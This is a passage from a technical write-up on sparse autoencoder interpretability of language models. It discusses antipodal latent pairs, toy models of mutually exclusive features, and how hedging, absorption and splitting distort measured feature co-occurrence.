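The best evidence of opposite directions in language models comes from the antipodal pairs of dense latents described earlier. Sun and colleagues found that the more often a latent is active, the more likely it is to form such a pair. This held for two kinds of SAE, in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and across layers. It would be expected if exclusion mattered most for common features, as it does in the two-feature calculation.

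The alternative is that each pair is one signed quantity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) supports this by calculating the best SAE for a single variable when latents can't be negative. If the variable is usually zero, one latent is enough, while a dense variable needs two latents with opposite directions. This also predicts that opposite pairs will be common among dense latents and rare among sparse ones, without assuming separate features that exclude each other. In the same paper, the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. Wieciech and colleagues found the same on synthetic data built from exclusive opposite pairs, where an ordinary SAE learned two directions per pair and their signed SAE learned one. Each pair in their data was two features, so a pair's disappearance doesn't show that it was a single signed feature.

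An SAE can also miss one feature of an antipodal pair. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained two SAEs on a toy model with known features and matched each feature to the latent with the most nearly parallel direction, ignoring sign. Some features matched almost perfectly, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997, but the latent never activated when the feature was present. In all five such cases across the two SAEs, the feature was one half of an antipodal pair and the latent represented the other half. Matching directions this way would count both features as recovered, even though the latent activates for only one of them.

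Language models might also combine mutually exclusive features in ways that a reconstruction model would not. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model can predict A's token exactly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is lower when the neuron responds the same way to A and B, although its output then doesn't distinguish them.

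For two exclusive features in one dimension, sharing one direction was the worst of the three codes under squared error. The prediction that such features take opposite directions therefore depends on how the network has to use them. So far, the evidence for it in language models consists of pairs of dense features, which have two plausible explanations, and a few cosine similarities that researchers measured for other purposes.

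### How sparse autoencoders distort the test

That an SAE rewards sparsity is only part of the problem. It can also change which features appear to occur together.

In one small experiment, researchers built inputs from two sets of two features, such as two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one feature from each set, so each feature was present half the time. A toy model with two dimensions stored the members of each set in opposite directions, even though none of the features was rare. When the researchers trained SAEs on the model's hidden layer, most of the SAEs learned the four combinations, such as "green square", whose directions lie halfway between those of a colour and a shape.

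The penalty on activity explains why the latents represent combinations of features. Suppose a colour and a shape are both present with the value 1. Two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while one latent for the combination needs only √2, the length of the diagonal. If the two values vary independently between 0 and 1, the combinations still have a slightly lower average total (0.94 compared with 1). Each feature is present on half of inputs, and a given colour and shape occur together on a quarter. But when the two values are always equal, someone who relied on the latents would conclude that the layer has four features that are each present on a quarter of inputs and never occur together.

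Readers of the experiment objected that this might not be an error. The SAE receives only the points in the hidden layer, and other sets of features could have produced the same points. When the values are always equal, the combinations may be the more natural description. The same objection applies to language models, whose true features nobody knows, so the co-occurrence rates of latents always depend partly on how the SAE divides up the activations.

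A different error, called hedging, affects SAEs that have too few latents. Suvorikova and colleagues mention in passing that correlated features distort such SAEs, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose a layer stores features A and B at right angles, each with the value 1 when present and a presence rate of 0.1, but the SAE has a latent only for A. To minimise squared error, the latent's direction should be the average activation when A is present minus the average when it is absent. Its component along B is then

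P(B given A) − P(B given not A)

The latent's component along B's direction is zero if features A and B are independent. If B is present on 80% of the inputs that contain A, the component is 0.78, and the latent has a cosine of 0.61 with B's direction. If A and B never occur together, the component is −0.11. The latent therefore has a positive component along features that often accompany A and a small negative component along those that exclude it, although the layer stores all these features at right angles. Two latents that often occur with the same missing feature also overlap; if each has a component of 0.78 along that feature, their cosine is 0.38.

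Absorption has the opposite effect on co-occurrence, in that it can turn features that occur together into latents that are never active together. Suvorikova and colleagues model it with two SAEs. One has separate latents for a general feature and a more specific one. In the other, when the specific feature is present, the general latent is off and a single latent represents both features. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and 2% mention a dog. Both features are present on 2% of inputs, ten times the rate expected if they were independent. After absorption, the animal latent is active on only 8% of inputs and never together with the dog latent. If the two features are equally strong and at right angles, the dog latent's direction overlaps strongly with the animal direction, with a cosine of 0.71.

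The errors affect measured presence and co-occurrence rates in different ways:

| What goes wrong | Presence rate | Co-occurrence rate | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents stand for combinations | Too low | Too low | Halfway between the features |
| Hedging | Too high if the latent also responds to the missing feature alone | Unknown for the missing feature | Lean towards features that occur together |
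| Absorption | Too low for the general feature | Too low, down to zero | Strong positive overlap |
| Splitting of one feature | Too low for each part | Zero if the parts divide up the inputs | Nearly the same |
| One latent for an opposite pair | Zero for one of the two | Zero | One is missing |
| Rare features not found | Average too high | Unknown for those features | Missing |

Absorption and splitting both create mutually exclusive latents with similar directions, so they could hide a real tendency for mutually exclusive features to point in opposite directions. Hedging could make this tendency appear in a layer that doesn't have it. A correlation between co-activation and angle, or the lack of one, is hard to interpret until researchers know how common each error is in their SAE.

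Labelling the text would solve part of this problem, because researchers could then count how often properties such as language or month occur, and which occur together, without using an SAE. They would still need to find each property's direction. The usual method subtracts the average activation without the property from the average with it, and the result leans towards the directions of correlated features in the same way as in the hedging calculation. Fitting the directions of all the labelled properties at once would remove the error caused by correlations among them, but not the error caused by correlated features that have no label.
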